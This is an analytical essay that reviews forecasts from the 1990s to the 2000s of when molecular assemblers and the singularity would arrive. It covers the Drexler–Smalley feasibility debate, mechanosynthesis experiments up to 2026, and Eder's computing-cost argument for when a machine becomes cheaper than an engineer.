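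Such dates extend the computing trend to estimate when components would shrink to molecular size, not when anyone would know how to build an assembler. They also weaken the case for a jump, since a technology that arrives just in time to keep computers on their curve does not put them 45 years ahead of it. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, expected a similar sequence, with molecular electronics helping Moore's law continue for thirty more years and assemblers to follow within about twenty, The Register (2000) reported. Chipmakers continued to rely on lithography well past 2010, so the need Merkle foresaw did not arise when he expected.

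Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology with Treder, thought that politics mattered more than technology. In *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*, Phoenix (2002) argued that nobody could give a sensible timeline, but he still offered three estimates. A government willing to spend a few billion dollars might have an assembler in five to eight years. Without such a government, he guessed that the supporting technologies would take ten years to become good enough for a commercial project, a number he admitted pulling "out of the air", and that it would take five more for someone to make a convincing business case, for a total of fifteen years, which he called likely. He thought that assemblers would almost certainly exist within thirty years, when a doctoral student might be able to build one.

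By January 2005 the Center was calling molecular manufacturing almost certain by 2020, twelve years earlier than Phoenix's figure for the same degree of confidence. Treder (2006), in *Predicting the Future*, defended the estimate as having "solid grounds" but didn't say what they were. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, reported that the Center had postponed its dates by about five years. Its "likely" date had been ten years away in 2005 and was seven to twelve years away in 2008, so it had hardly come closer.

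| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Possible or early date | Likely or central date | Almost certain or late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1995 | | 2015 | |
| Merkle | 1997 | 2010 | | 2020 |
| Krieger and colleagues | about 1998 | 2008 | 2018 to 2023 | |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | 2002 | 2012, then 2010 | 2020 |
| Phoenix | 2002 | 2012 | 2017 | 2032 |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
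| Kurzweil | 2005 | | 2025 | |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2008 | 2010 to 2015 | 2015 to 2020 | 2020 to 2025 |

Treder was encouraged that mainstream scientists had moved in the opposite direction, from "never" to perhaps around 2030. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future*, for example, predicts that the field will expand to molecular nanosystems after 2015 to 2020. But these are networks of molecules that need not include a machine that copies itself, so the two camps may have been giving dates for different events.

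Later assessments are much more cautious. The Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 to promote Drexler's vision, saw no sign 32 years later that anyone was close to perfecting such a device, and wondered whether the technology would always appear to be about twenty years away. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* gives a guess of 1 to 2 per cent for the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 if transformative AI does not come first.

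### What the evidence measured

The forecasters had evidence that nanotechnology was advancing, but they could infer little from it about how far away an assembler was. Krieger and colleagues pointed to the letters "IBM", which scientists at the company had spelled out in xenon atoms, and to the millions of dollars a year that the Japanese government was spending. Yudkowsky mentioned the same letters, the fact that researchers had made chemical bonds by mechanical manipulation, and coverage in *Time* and *Business Week*. The experiments showed that people could position atoms, but the money and articles showed only interest, much of it in materials research that was not aimed at assemblers. In 2002, Phoenix knew of nobody trying to build an assembler. The closest was Zyvex, a small company doing basic research and developing intermediate products.

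The Center relied mostly on theory. Treder argued in 2005 that researchers had studied molecular manufacturing intensively on paper, that nobody had found a fatal problem, and that a self-copying system might be simpler to design than a desktop computer's processor. If correct, this shows that an assembler is possible, but it gives no reason to expect one in 2015 rather than 2115. In 2008 Treder himself wrote that feasibility and imminence were separate factors. He also acknowledged that without a case for urgency, the Center's other positions might be only "of academic interest", so the Center had a reason to favour early dates.

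Merkle's article contains figures that could have been used to measure progress, although he did not use them to set a date. The first is accuracy. An assembler that places one or a few atoms at a time must make fewer than one error in a billion operations. Chemists consider a reaction that converts 99 per cent of its ingredients very good, but its error rate of one in a hundred is ten million times too high. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, make perhaps one error in 10,000, and only DNA copying comes near the target.

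The second is speed. An assembler needs a few hundred million operations to copy itself, so to finish in a day it must complete each one in about a third of a millisecond. A scanning probe microscope, the instrument that had moved the xenon atoms, took hours to arrange a few. At one hour per atom, 300 million operations would take 34,000 years. Even at the pace of a ribosome, which adds a building block every few tens of milliseconds, they would take more than three months.

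A forecaster could have tracked these figures from year to year and extrapolated them, as Moore had done with components on a chip. A ten-million-fold improvement is 23 doublings, but none of the forecasts in the table includes an estimate of how long each doubling takes. Merkle also thought that engineers could relax both requirements by building with larger molecular blocks instead of single atoms, so the improvement needed depended on a design that nobody had yet chosen.

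### Yudkowsky's CRNS dates

Yudkowsky was unusual in attaching probabilities to a nanotechnology date. They appear in an appendix to "The Plan to Singularity", a book-length strategy document he made public on 1 January 2000. The appendix uses "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) time, his term for when a technology would arrive at the present pace if no other breakthrough came first.

For nanotechnology, Yudkowsky started from Drexler's estimate of 2015 and the other experts' guesses, and adjusted them for developments since 1995. He gave it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, with a median of 2012. He then moved the median to 2010 "or earlier", citing reported breakthroughs and announcements of massive investment. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040.

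In July 1999, Yudkowsky had given the Extropians dates of 2015, 2020 and 2040 for the same three technologies. The predicted date for nanotechnology therefore moved five years earlier in less than two years, while the other two dates did not change.

The dates confused some readers because each was estimated without regard to the others. A list member writing as den Otter asked how Yudkowsky could expect 25 years between assemblers and uploading if assemblers were as powerful as he said. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, answered that the 2040 date for uploading assumed no nanotechnology. Once nanotechnology existed, uploading would take about four more years, so if assemblers came in 2015, he expected uploading in 2019.

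Den Otter also checked the source for 2040, an article by Merkle that Yudkowsky had summarised as "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040", and could not find the claim in it. Yudkowsky looked again and agreed that it was not there, since the article proposed only a detailed wiring diagram of a brain. He still thought he remembered a 2040 estimate from somewhere, and the figure went into the Plan unchanged.

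His ranges for nanotechnology are precise enough to test. They left at most a 5 per cent chance that it would arrive after 2020, but nobody had built an assembler by December 2026. No other breakthrough before 2020 upset the conditions of the forecast. He based the ranges on experts' best guesses, and experts who share an assumption can agree closely and all be wrong.

### How nanotechnology became a deadline for AI

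Yudkowsky wanted AI to come first because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world. In his second timeline, military replicators would appear three months after the first assembler, and shields against accidental runaway replicators only after a year. He did not believe anyone would ever have a shield against military replicators. A working lunar colony, where some people might escape, would take two years.

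He also thought nuclear war was unlikely because nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that nanotechnological weapons lacked. He predicted that if Zyvex succeeded, the US government would confiscate the technology and then either conquer the world or try to keep the secret. If the secret got out, another country might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He saw the outcome as a dictatorship or a "nanowar", though he admitted he was not sure how events would unfold. In the Plan he wrote that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each. This is a serious gap because his argument depends on weapons coming well before defences.

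If the argument is right, the date for nanotechnology is the latest safe date for AI. Yudkowsky's two ranges fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of a little over four years, which makes it possible to calculate the odds that AI would arrive first. He did not publish this calculation, and the last column assumes that the spread stayed the same when he moved the median.

| Year in which AI arrives | Chance that nanotechnology comes first (median 2012) | Chance that nanotechnology comes first (median 2010) |
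|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 2010 | 32 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 2020 | 97 per cent | 99 per cent |

At the ordinary pace of AI research, nanotechnology would almost certainly arrive before AI. Based on the revised date, finishing an AI in 2010 would give humanity even odds of getting there first, and finishing in 2005 would make losing the race fairly unlikely. The Plan therefore aims for 2010 and calls 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky thought effort could close the ten-year gap because AI was comparatively easy to invest in and speed up. He considered the race unwinnable for uploading, which was thirty years behind nanotechnology and needed large laboratories.

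He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. Programmers could design a crude "brute-force" seed AI in advance, too demanding for any existing computer, and run it as soon as assemblers produced a powerful enough one. The singularity would then follow nanotechnology by little more than the time needed to build the first molecular computers. In the usual formula, this makes the lag zero, because the software is finished before the hardware exists. He left open whether brute force could reach human intelligence, but offered Deep Blue as a hopeful example, crediting it with two billion chess moves a second, ten times the real figure.

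### Target dates and forecasts

Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced the Plan with the words "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." The Plan states that this is not the most likely date, so missing it would not mean that a forecast had failed. The target of 2005 to 2010 was also not based on progress in AI. It became more urgent when Yudkowsky moved his median date for nanotechnology from 2012 to 2010, although nothing about AI had changed.

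Yudkowsky based his forecast of AI by 2020 on his low opinion of AI researchers, although his computing arithmetic had put brain-equivalent hardware at nearly the same date, 2021. When someone on the Extropians list asked him in September 1999 where the 2020 figure came from, he replied that it was how long he thought AI researchers would take "to think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not in charge. He added that he would *like* to have it done by 2005, a hope that depended on his leading the work.

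In 1994, according to the Foresight Institute, Drexler gave two "conservative" figures for nanotechnology: people counting on its benefits should plan on twenty years, and people worried that a competitor would get it first should plan on ten. A cautious person therefore had to prepare for both 2004 and 2014, though neither year was Drexler's best guess.

Yudkowsky gave 2008 as the date he hoped for in the timeline of October 1999, but by January 2001 he was describing it as the date he expected. His resources hardly justified the change. The Plan estimates that about $100,000 would be enough to start the project and $300,000 enough to keep it going for three years, and it acknowledges that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the singularity.

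## Whether assemblers can be built, and what nanotechnology research has produced

Anyone who gave a date for the first assembler assumed that such a machine is possible, which several prominent scientists disputed. By December 2026 nobody had built an assembler or shown that one would break a law of physics. But experimenters had begun to carry out single steps of the chemistry it would need.

### Drexler's case

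Drexler proposed in 1981 that machines could build complex objects by mechanically positioning molecules so that each reacts at a chosen site, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. He worked out the details in *Nanosystems* and summarised them in letters exchanged with the chemist Richard Smalley. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange to readers of a chemistry magazine in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

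In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid and react when they happen to meet in the right way. In Drexler's scheme, called mechanosynthesis, conveyors and arms bring them together. He claimed that this would prevent most side reactions, because the molecules that would take part in them would never meet. The machine could also hold two molecules in the best orientation while their vibrations knocked them together more than a trillion times a second. He calculated that, with well-chosen molecules, a device could complete about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches. He also claimed that a moving part shrunk by a factor of a million could repeat its motion a million times as often, so a factory of such parts could make a million times as much for its mass.

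One of his examples shows how a tool might add carbon to a workpiece. The tool carries a small reactive molecule and pushes it into a strained double bond on the surface. The tool then twists 90 degrees, which breaks one of its two bonds to the molecule, and pulls away to break the other.

By 2003 Drexler was describing desktop factories instead of free-roaming assemblers. They would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", but they could build more factories, so the economic argument for self-copying machines still applied.

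### Smalley's fingers

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), made two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction site to control a reaction, and that its "fingers" would not all fit because they would themselves be made of atoms. He called this the fat fingers problem. His second objection, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and could not be released.

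Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would move whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, also do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted the comparison but objected that enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology needs. If the assembler worked without water, he wrote, Drexler had to describe a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that his machines would add control of position to reactions like those. Smalley replied that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will get a reaction, but usually the wrong one.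 He expected the list of reactions that work reliably to be "a very, very short list".

The Foresight Nanotech Institute later reported that Smalley had come to agree that assemblers could use something like enzymes for precise chemistry. Smalley had accepted this only for machines that work in water, and he ended the exchange by saying that an assembler could not be built on Drexler's principles. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and expected the technology by the 2020s.

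Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. The argument about the list of reactions was still unresolved in 2003. Drexler's calculations were not backed by any experiment in which a machine built something this way. Smalley was relying on his judgement as a chemist, without a calculation showing that it would fail.

### Jones on heat, water and sticky surfaces

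Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, was more sympathetic to the goal and more worried about the machinery. He thought Drexler's most compelling argument was that cells are full of sophisticated nanoscale machines, as he wrote in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. Drexler inferred that engineers with better materials ought to do much better than evolution. Jones thought that evolution had adapted those soft materials to conditions in which rigid machinery works badly. The Kurzweil Library (2004) lists his three difficulties:

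- Water is effectively very thick at this scale, so a small moving part meets strong resistance. (Physicists describe this as a low Reynolds number.)
- Brownian motion, the jostling that heat causes, shakes every part constantly.
- Surfaces attract one another strongly, so parts that touch tend to stick.

A factory that works in a vacuum avoids the first difficulty but not the other two. Jones did not think that rigid nanomachines contradicted any physical law, but he doubted that engineers could achieve the close tolerances they take for granted in larger machines. The Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* noted that *IEEE Spectrum* later gave one of his articles a subtitle saying that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics". That claim is stronger than Jones's own position in 2004.

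A short calculation shows what the dispute about heat depends on. The tip of an arm behaves roughly like a weight on a spring, and heat makes it wander by a typical distance σ in each direction:

**σ = √(k_B × temperature ÷ stiffness)**

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre wanders by about 0.06 nanometres and is more than 0.1 nanometres off target about 12 per cent of the time. An atom is a few tenths of a nanometre across. An arm ten times as stiff misses by more than 0.1 nanometres about once in a million tries. Merkle's standard of fewer than one error in a billion operations would require a stiffness of about 15 newtons per metre at room temperature, or 0.2 at 4 kelvin, which is four degrees above absolute zero.

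Heat therefore does not rule out an assembler if its arm is stiff enough. The arm Merkle described for MIT Technology Review would be 100 nanometres long and have a few million atoms and about 100 moving parts. It would have no lubricant, because at that scale a lubricant molecule would act more like grit. Nobody has built such an arm, and experiments would have to show whether something with so many joints and bearings can be stiff enough and whether its parts would slide or stick.

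In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reply to similar objections points out that microscopes already position single atoms at room temperature despite thermal motion. But those microscopes are large instruments that hold one small tip, so they don't show that a nanoscale arm could do the same. The reply is stronger on the worry that the surfaces of tiny pieces of diamond would turn into graphite, since adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond structure with hydrogen on its surface, survives melting at 270 °C.

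### What the money paid for

While this argument went on, governments were spending heavily on a different kind of research that was also called nanotechnology. The United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the initiative coordinates the work of federal agencies but does not fund research itself. Most of that work concerned new materials and small devices. Jones, in *The future of nanotechnology*, called this "evolutionary" nanotechnology, as opposed to Drexler's "radical" kind, and expected more and more of its products to reach the market over the following five years.

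The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, argued that when lawmakers discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology, they had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind, but the industry's aims were closer to making products such as stain-free trousers. By then Drexler had started calling his goal "molecular manufacturing" to limit the confusion. Smalley, a leading advocate of the federal programme, also had a reason to keep the two apart, since he feared that stories about dangerous nanobots would weaken public support for the field.

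The investment announcements that helped persuade Yudkowsky to bring his median date forward were therefore not a measure of progress towards assemblers. A billion dollars spent on coatings and carbon nanotubes might produce some useful instruments, but a forecaster could not calculate how much nearer, if at all, it brings an assembler.

### The 2006 review and the 2007 roadmap

In a December 2003 law, Congress asked the National Research Council to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, parts come together by themselves as heat moves them about. That question was easy because manufacturers already used the process. The council's committee also chose to consider a harder question, whether anyone could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision.

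The National Research Council found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that many key ideas lacked experimental demonstrations. A calculation that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, or the best way to develop them. It compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and with current studies of space elevators. Engineers have since built the rockets but not the elevators, so the comparison doesn't indicate whether assemblers will work.

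The committee wanted agencies to fund researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory, starting with small proof-of-principle studies. It also estimated that chipmaking, a related technology, would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046, if the smallest feature that factories could make continued to halve every five years. Merkle had used the same trend in 1997 to argue that molecular manufacturing would have to arrive by 2010 or 2020.

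The next year, supporters of Drexler's programme published a plan, Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007). Drexler helped lead the project, and Jones took part in its workshops and working groups. The plan concludes that atomically precise manufacturing would launch an industrial revolution, but it acknowledges that experts disagree strongly about how soon. The closest it comes to a date is its claim that Moore's law would demand atomic precision "probably in the next 15 years or less", or by 2022. Chipmakers instead introduced extreme ultraviolet lithography in 2019 and continued without atomic precision.

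The roadmap's requests are more useful than its date, because they list what was missing:

- microscope tips whose atoms are in a known and stable arrangement, and tips that can pick up and release a molecule in a known position
- positioning to better than 0.1 nanometres in at least three directions
- software for designing atomically precise parts
- large frameworks of DNA, and engineered proteins that attach to them at chosen places

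According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology roadmap for atomically-precise manufacturing*, Paul Burrows, a participant from a national laboratory, said the roadmap was meant to close a "vision gap" between present abilities and large-scale manufacturing.

J. Storrs Hall, another participant, wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* that a well-funded project trying many routes at once might produce limited laboratory prototypes in a decade, "but there won't be such an effort". He therefore estimated 2030 or even 2040, and asked how soon anyone would have landed on the Moon without the Apollo project. He thought AI engineers might shorten the time between the first nanomachines and their practical use, whereas some forecasters expected assemblers to supply the hardware for AI.

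Like Phoenix's estimates of 2002, Hall's depends on a budget, so a forecaster has to predict politics as well as chemistry.

### Removing and replacing single atoms

Experimenters have pursued atomic precision mainly with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a sharp metal tip very close to a surface and measures the current that crosses the gap. The tip can also change what it touches, and in 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used such a tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction.

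In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois developed a method with more practical uses. They covered a silicon crystal with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and used current from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to knock off chosen atoms. The exposed silicon then reacts with a gas while the remaining hydrogen protects the rest of the surface. By 2004 scientists in Australia had used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in silicon, as parts for a quantum computer.

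The method is precise but slow. In *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), James Owen, Emma Fowler and Reza Moheimani put the writing speed at about 100 atoms a second and report that current methods place the added atoms to within one atomic spacing. A higher voltage raises the speed to about 1,000 atoms a second but loses the precision, leaving lines 4 to 5 nanometres wide with rough edges, according to *Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2024). One experimental device, a single phosphorus atom next to a small island of phosphorus atoms, took more than two weeks of an operator's time. John Randall of Zyvex Labs estimates that a single tip working at this resolution would need more than 200 hours to write one square micron, an area far smaller than the cross-section of a human hair.

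In 2002, Zyvex was the company that came closest to working on an assembler. Randall still sees mechanosynthesis as the long-term goal, but he calls building anything large atom by atom "daunting". He proposes using many tips in parallel to make smaller machines, which would then make even smaller ones.

Putting atoms back is harder than removing them. In 2017 two groups transferred a hydrogen atom from a tip to a bare silicon atom, which meant an operator could correct a mistake. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026), in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, recall that their group at Nottingham had tried this and failed. They attribute much of the difficulty to the tip, because microscopists seldom know how its last few atoms are arranged and often reshape it by pressing it into the surface until the image improves.

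The Nottingham group has also built small clusters of copper. In one run they put down five single atoms in a row by lowering the tip 0.68 nanometres each time, but they describe this as an exception, since the tip often drops a clump after the first atom. Other groups have made hundreds of single-atom transfers more consistently. The Nottingham group also made a compact triangle of three copper atoms by adding atoms from above. Pushing the atoms together along the surface had always produced a straight line instead.

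### Molecules as tools

The closest experiments so far to what Drexler described come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing and where Merkle is a researcher. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of not knowing how the atoms in the microscope's tip are arranged by reversing the usual setup. The researchers scatter tall molecules over a flat silicon surface and hold a silicon chip with a flat end above them. Each molecule acts as a tip and produces an image of the chip. The researchers know where each molecule's atoms are because chemists made the molecules, and when one is used up they move to the next.

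A molecule can also react with the chip. In the first demonstration, the researchers lined up a molecule with a chosen hydrogen atom, switched off the voltage and brought the two together. The molecule pulled the hydrogen off in 27 of 28 trials, with no current to drive the reaction.

Five months later, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used similar molecules to add carbon. The procedure has four steps:

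1. The researchers remove two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They raise the voltage to knock an iodine atom off the end of a molecule, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
3. They set the voltage to zero and move the chip towards the molecule, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt and taking an image after each one, until something changes.
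4. The carbon bonds to the silicon. As the chip moves away, the weakest link is the bond between the carbon pair and a germanium atom in the molecule, so the pair stays on the chip.

The first carbon pair ended up in the right place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. Placing a second pair beside it worked 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then added another pair to each, making two chains of four carbon atoms, and these steps worked 92 and 84 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, all four succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

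On bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen, the same kind of molecule was much less reliable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report that the molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They could usually complete no more than about five steps before something went wrong.

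They then redesigned the molecule to favour the unwanted reaction. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond to the carbon pair from about 5.2 to 5.5 electronvolts, and shortened its legs. The new molecule kept its carbon and removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. The researchers used it to cut shapes about ten atoms in size.

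These results settle part of the argument between Drexler and Smalley. Mechanical positioning can make and break strong bonds in a vacuum, without water or an enzyme, whereas Smalley had thought that a tool precise enough to do this would need a liquid. But he was right that pushing molecules together often gives the wrong reaction, as it did on bare silicon nearly half the time. The researchers solved this problem as Drexler had said they should, by changing the surface or the tool. So far, the method can reliably perform only a few reactions, which remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms, all on one kind of crystal.

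Jones's objections are mostly untested. The carbon experiments took place at 4 kelvin, where thermal motion is nearly nine times smaller than at room temperature. They used a large microscope for positioning and had no nanoscale bearings that could stick.

The success rates are less impressive for building anything large, because errors accumulate. At 93 per cent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about one in 900. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2 per cent. Showing in the same way that errors are as rare as one in a billion would take about three billion attempts without a failure. Correcting errors would relax that requirement, and Blue and colleagues have made a start by removing a stray silicon atom left on the surface by an earlier step.

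### DNA and proteins

In 2003 Drexler suggested starting with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid, rather than relying on microscopes alone, and using those machines to gain more control later. Research on this route has produced much larger objects. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology introduced in 2006, chemists fold a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape by adding short strands that pin parts of it together. The 2007 roadmap already described DNA frameworks of about a million atoms with many distinct attachment points.

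That is nearly the number of atoms in Merkle's arm, so size alone is not the obstacle. But DNA is soft and forms these shapes in water, so Smalley's question about what such a system can make also applies here. Self-assembly also cannot correct mistakes, as the National Research Council pointed out, so the chance of a faulty product rises with the number of parts.

Some of these structures move. By 2006 researchers had fitted a rotating protein, one that cells use to make their chemical fuel, with a switch that stops it when they add zinc and restarts it when they remove the zinc. In 2017 Lulu Qian's group at the California Institute of Technology reported a DNA robot that wandered at random over an origami sheet, picked up two kinds of molecule and put them in separate piles. It took about a day to sort six molecules. The robot moves finished molecules, but it does not make new bonds of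 the kind an assembler would need.

Protein design has advanced faster, largely because of AI. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, and about 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. This figure is not comparable with the 93 per cent for placing carbon, because a designer can test many proteins, discard the failures and have bacteria copy the one that works, whereas a machine that places atoms has to succeed at nearly every step. Proteins that bind to chosen targets are among the parts the roadmap called for, but they are still a long way from a protein machine that could build with silicon or diamond.

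### The distance from an assembler in December 2026

No existing device is close to a general assembler. The table compares Merkle's requirements with what experimenters have done using a probe or a molecular tool.

| | Merkle's assembler | Experiments by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of structure | a few million atoms for one arm | 18 carbon atoms in the largest pattern by Cowie and colleagues |
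| Speed | about 3,000 operations a second, to copy itself in a day | about 100 hydrogen atoms removed a second; adding carbon requires an image after every attempt |
| Errors | fewer than one in a billion operations | 3 to 16 per cent when adding carbon; none in 163 silicon removals by Blue and colleagues |
| Materials | a wide range of structures | carbon and silicon on the surface of a silicon crystal |
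| Self-copying | yes | none |

The gap is widest in the last row. The Ottawa machine is a laboratory microscope with a chip three millimetres wide, and it cannot make any of its own parts. Each of its molecular tools delivers one pair of carbon atoms and can be used only once, so building an arm of three million carbon atoms would take one and a half million tools, which chemists have to make by ordinary methods. Without self-copying, there is no thousandfold growth in ten days and no reason to expect the products to be as cheap as potatoes.

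Going from 18 atoms to three million would take about 17 doublings. A curve drawn from the single hydrogen atom of December 2025 to the 18 carbon atoms of May 2026 would rest on only two points, as Yudkowsky's date of 2008 did. It would reach three million atoms within a few years.

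## Two forecasts of the 2000s: Eder's cost threshold and Goertzel's ten-year programme

Some forecasters reached similar dates without relying on molecular assemblers. In January 2003 Dani Eder, a member of the SL4 mailing list, used computer prices to estimate when a machine would be cheaper than an engineer, and dated the singularity to between 2015 and 2030. Three years later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said it could happen within ten years if people tried hard enough. He based this on how long a team of programmers would need to build such a machine.

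### The value of a machine engineer

Eder had already forecast a date of 2035 in 1993, and AI Impacts includes that forecast in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. He supported it with a hardware extrapolation and with the hyperbolic growth of the human population, which follows a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date.

His 2003 argument was about economics. Michael LaTorra (2003), in *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI*, quoted it in a reply to the list. (The letters stand for "the end of the world as we know it".) Eder was looking for an "economic crossover", when computing power becomes cheaper than brain power for general design work:

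1. A computer that did the work of one design engineer, running all day and every day, would be worth about $3 million.
2. A brain is equivalent to between 100 and 100,000 teraflops. A teraflop is 10^12 operations a second, so these are the same bounds as Bostrom's, 10^14 and 10^17.
3. The machine is therefore worth buying when a teraflop costs $3 million ÷ 100 = $30,000, if the low estimate is right, or $3 million ÷ 100,000 = $30, if the high one is.
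4. Eder thought these prices were 5 to 20 years away, which means 2008 to 2023.
5. He allowed seven more years for people to put the computers to good use, which gives 2015 to 2030.

His arithmetic is correct and assumes that the price halves every eighteen months, which gives ten halvings, or a thousandfold fall, in fifteen years. At that pace, a price of $30,000 in 2008 implies about $300,000 in 2003. This was somewhat optimistic, since even Virginia Tech's cheap Macintosh cluster cost about $600,000 per teraflop a year later.

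The $3 million figure is reasonable. A machine that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as many as an engineer. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, the machine does about $660,000 worth of work a year and earns back its price in under five years. The exact value matters little, because if the machine were worth only $1 million, the dates would move by less than two and a half years, whereas the uncertainty about the brain moves them by fifteen.

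Eder's choice to base the threshold on the value of the work matters much more. Kurzweil's threshold was $1,000 for computing power equal to a brain's. If the cost halves every eighteen months, an employer willing to pay $3 million can buy that power about seventeen years earlier. Eder's approach also answers Moravec's remark that nobody would spend $20 million on one artificial human, by estimating how much somebody would spend.

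### What a teraflop has cost since

Eder's price forecast was good. By 2017 the GTX 1080 Ti graphics card had brought the cost of a teraflop down to about $70. If the cost fell steadily to that level from the Virginia Tech cluster's price, it passed $30,000 in 2008, the year Eder expected. But the cluster was a complete computer and the card is only a component, so the cost of a teraflop from graphics cards alone probably fell below $30,000 some years earlier.

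The lower price, $30 per teraflop, is easier to date. The RTX 5090 cost about $20 per teraflop in 2025, so graphics cards fell below $30 between 2017 and 2025, or around 2022 if the price fell steadily. Eder had predicted 2023. A thousand of these cards perform 10^17 operations a second for about $2 million, which leaves $1 million of his budget for everything needed to connect and run them.

| Brain estimate | Price at which the machine pays | Eder's year for that price | Year reached | Seven years later |
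|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $30,000 per teraflop | 2008 | by about 2008 | by about 2015 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's later figure) | $3,000 | 2013, at Eder's pace | by about 2012 | by about 2019 |
| 10^17 | $30 | 2023 | around 2022 | around 2029 |

The first two rows have failed as forecasts of the singularity. Seven years after computers reached the price, nobody had a machine that could replace a design engineer. The last row is still open as of December 2026.

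Eder allowed seven years only for making use of the computers, with no separate time for writing the program, so his forecast also omits the software lag or, at best, includes it in the seven years. David Waltz had been more cautious in 1988. According to AI Impacts, he expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. Adding twenty years to Eder's price dates would give 2028 to 2043.

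The price forecast would also have held up less well with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over a quarter of a century, but only tenfold every ten to sixteen years over the latest six to eight years. People still disagree about which pace to extrapolate. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* projects that computing will become about ten times cheaper between 2023 and 2030 if the trend is exponential, and about a thousand times cheaper if it is faster than exponential.

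If a machine engineer needed 10^19 operations a second, Kurzweil's estimate for a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain, the price of computing would have to fall to 30 cents per teraflop. Starting from $20 in 2025, it would reach that level around 2029 at the faster pace and around 2038 at the slower one.

### LaTorra's reply

LaTorra thought the economic reasoning was sound but the numbers were too uncertain to help much in "pinning down the date range". The uncertain numbers he named were the computing power of a brain, the cost of computing, and the time needed for useful deployment. He suggested that deployment might take much less time for the coming machines than it had for personal computers.

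He was right about the brain, which alone accounts for the width of Eder's forecast window. He was too pessimistic about cost, which turned out to be the most predictable of the three. The deployment time is still untested because there is nothing yet to deploy.

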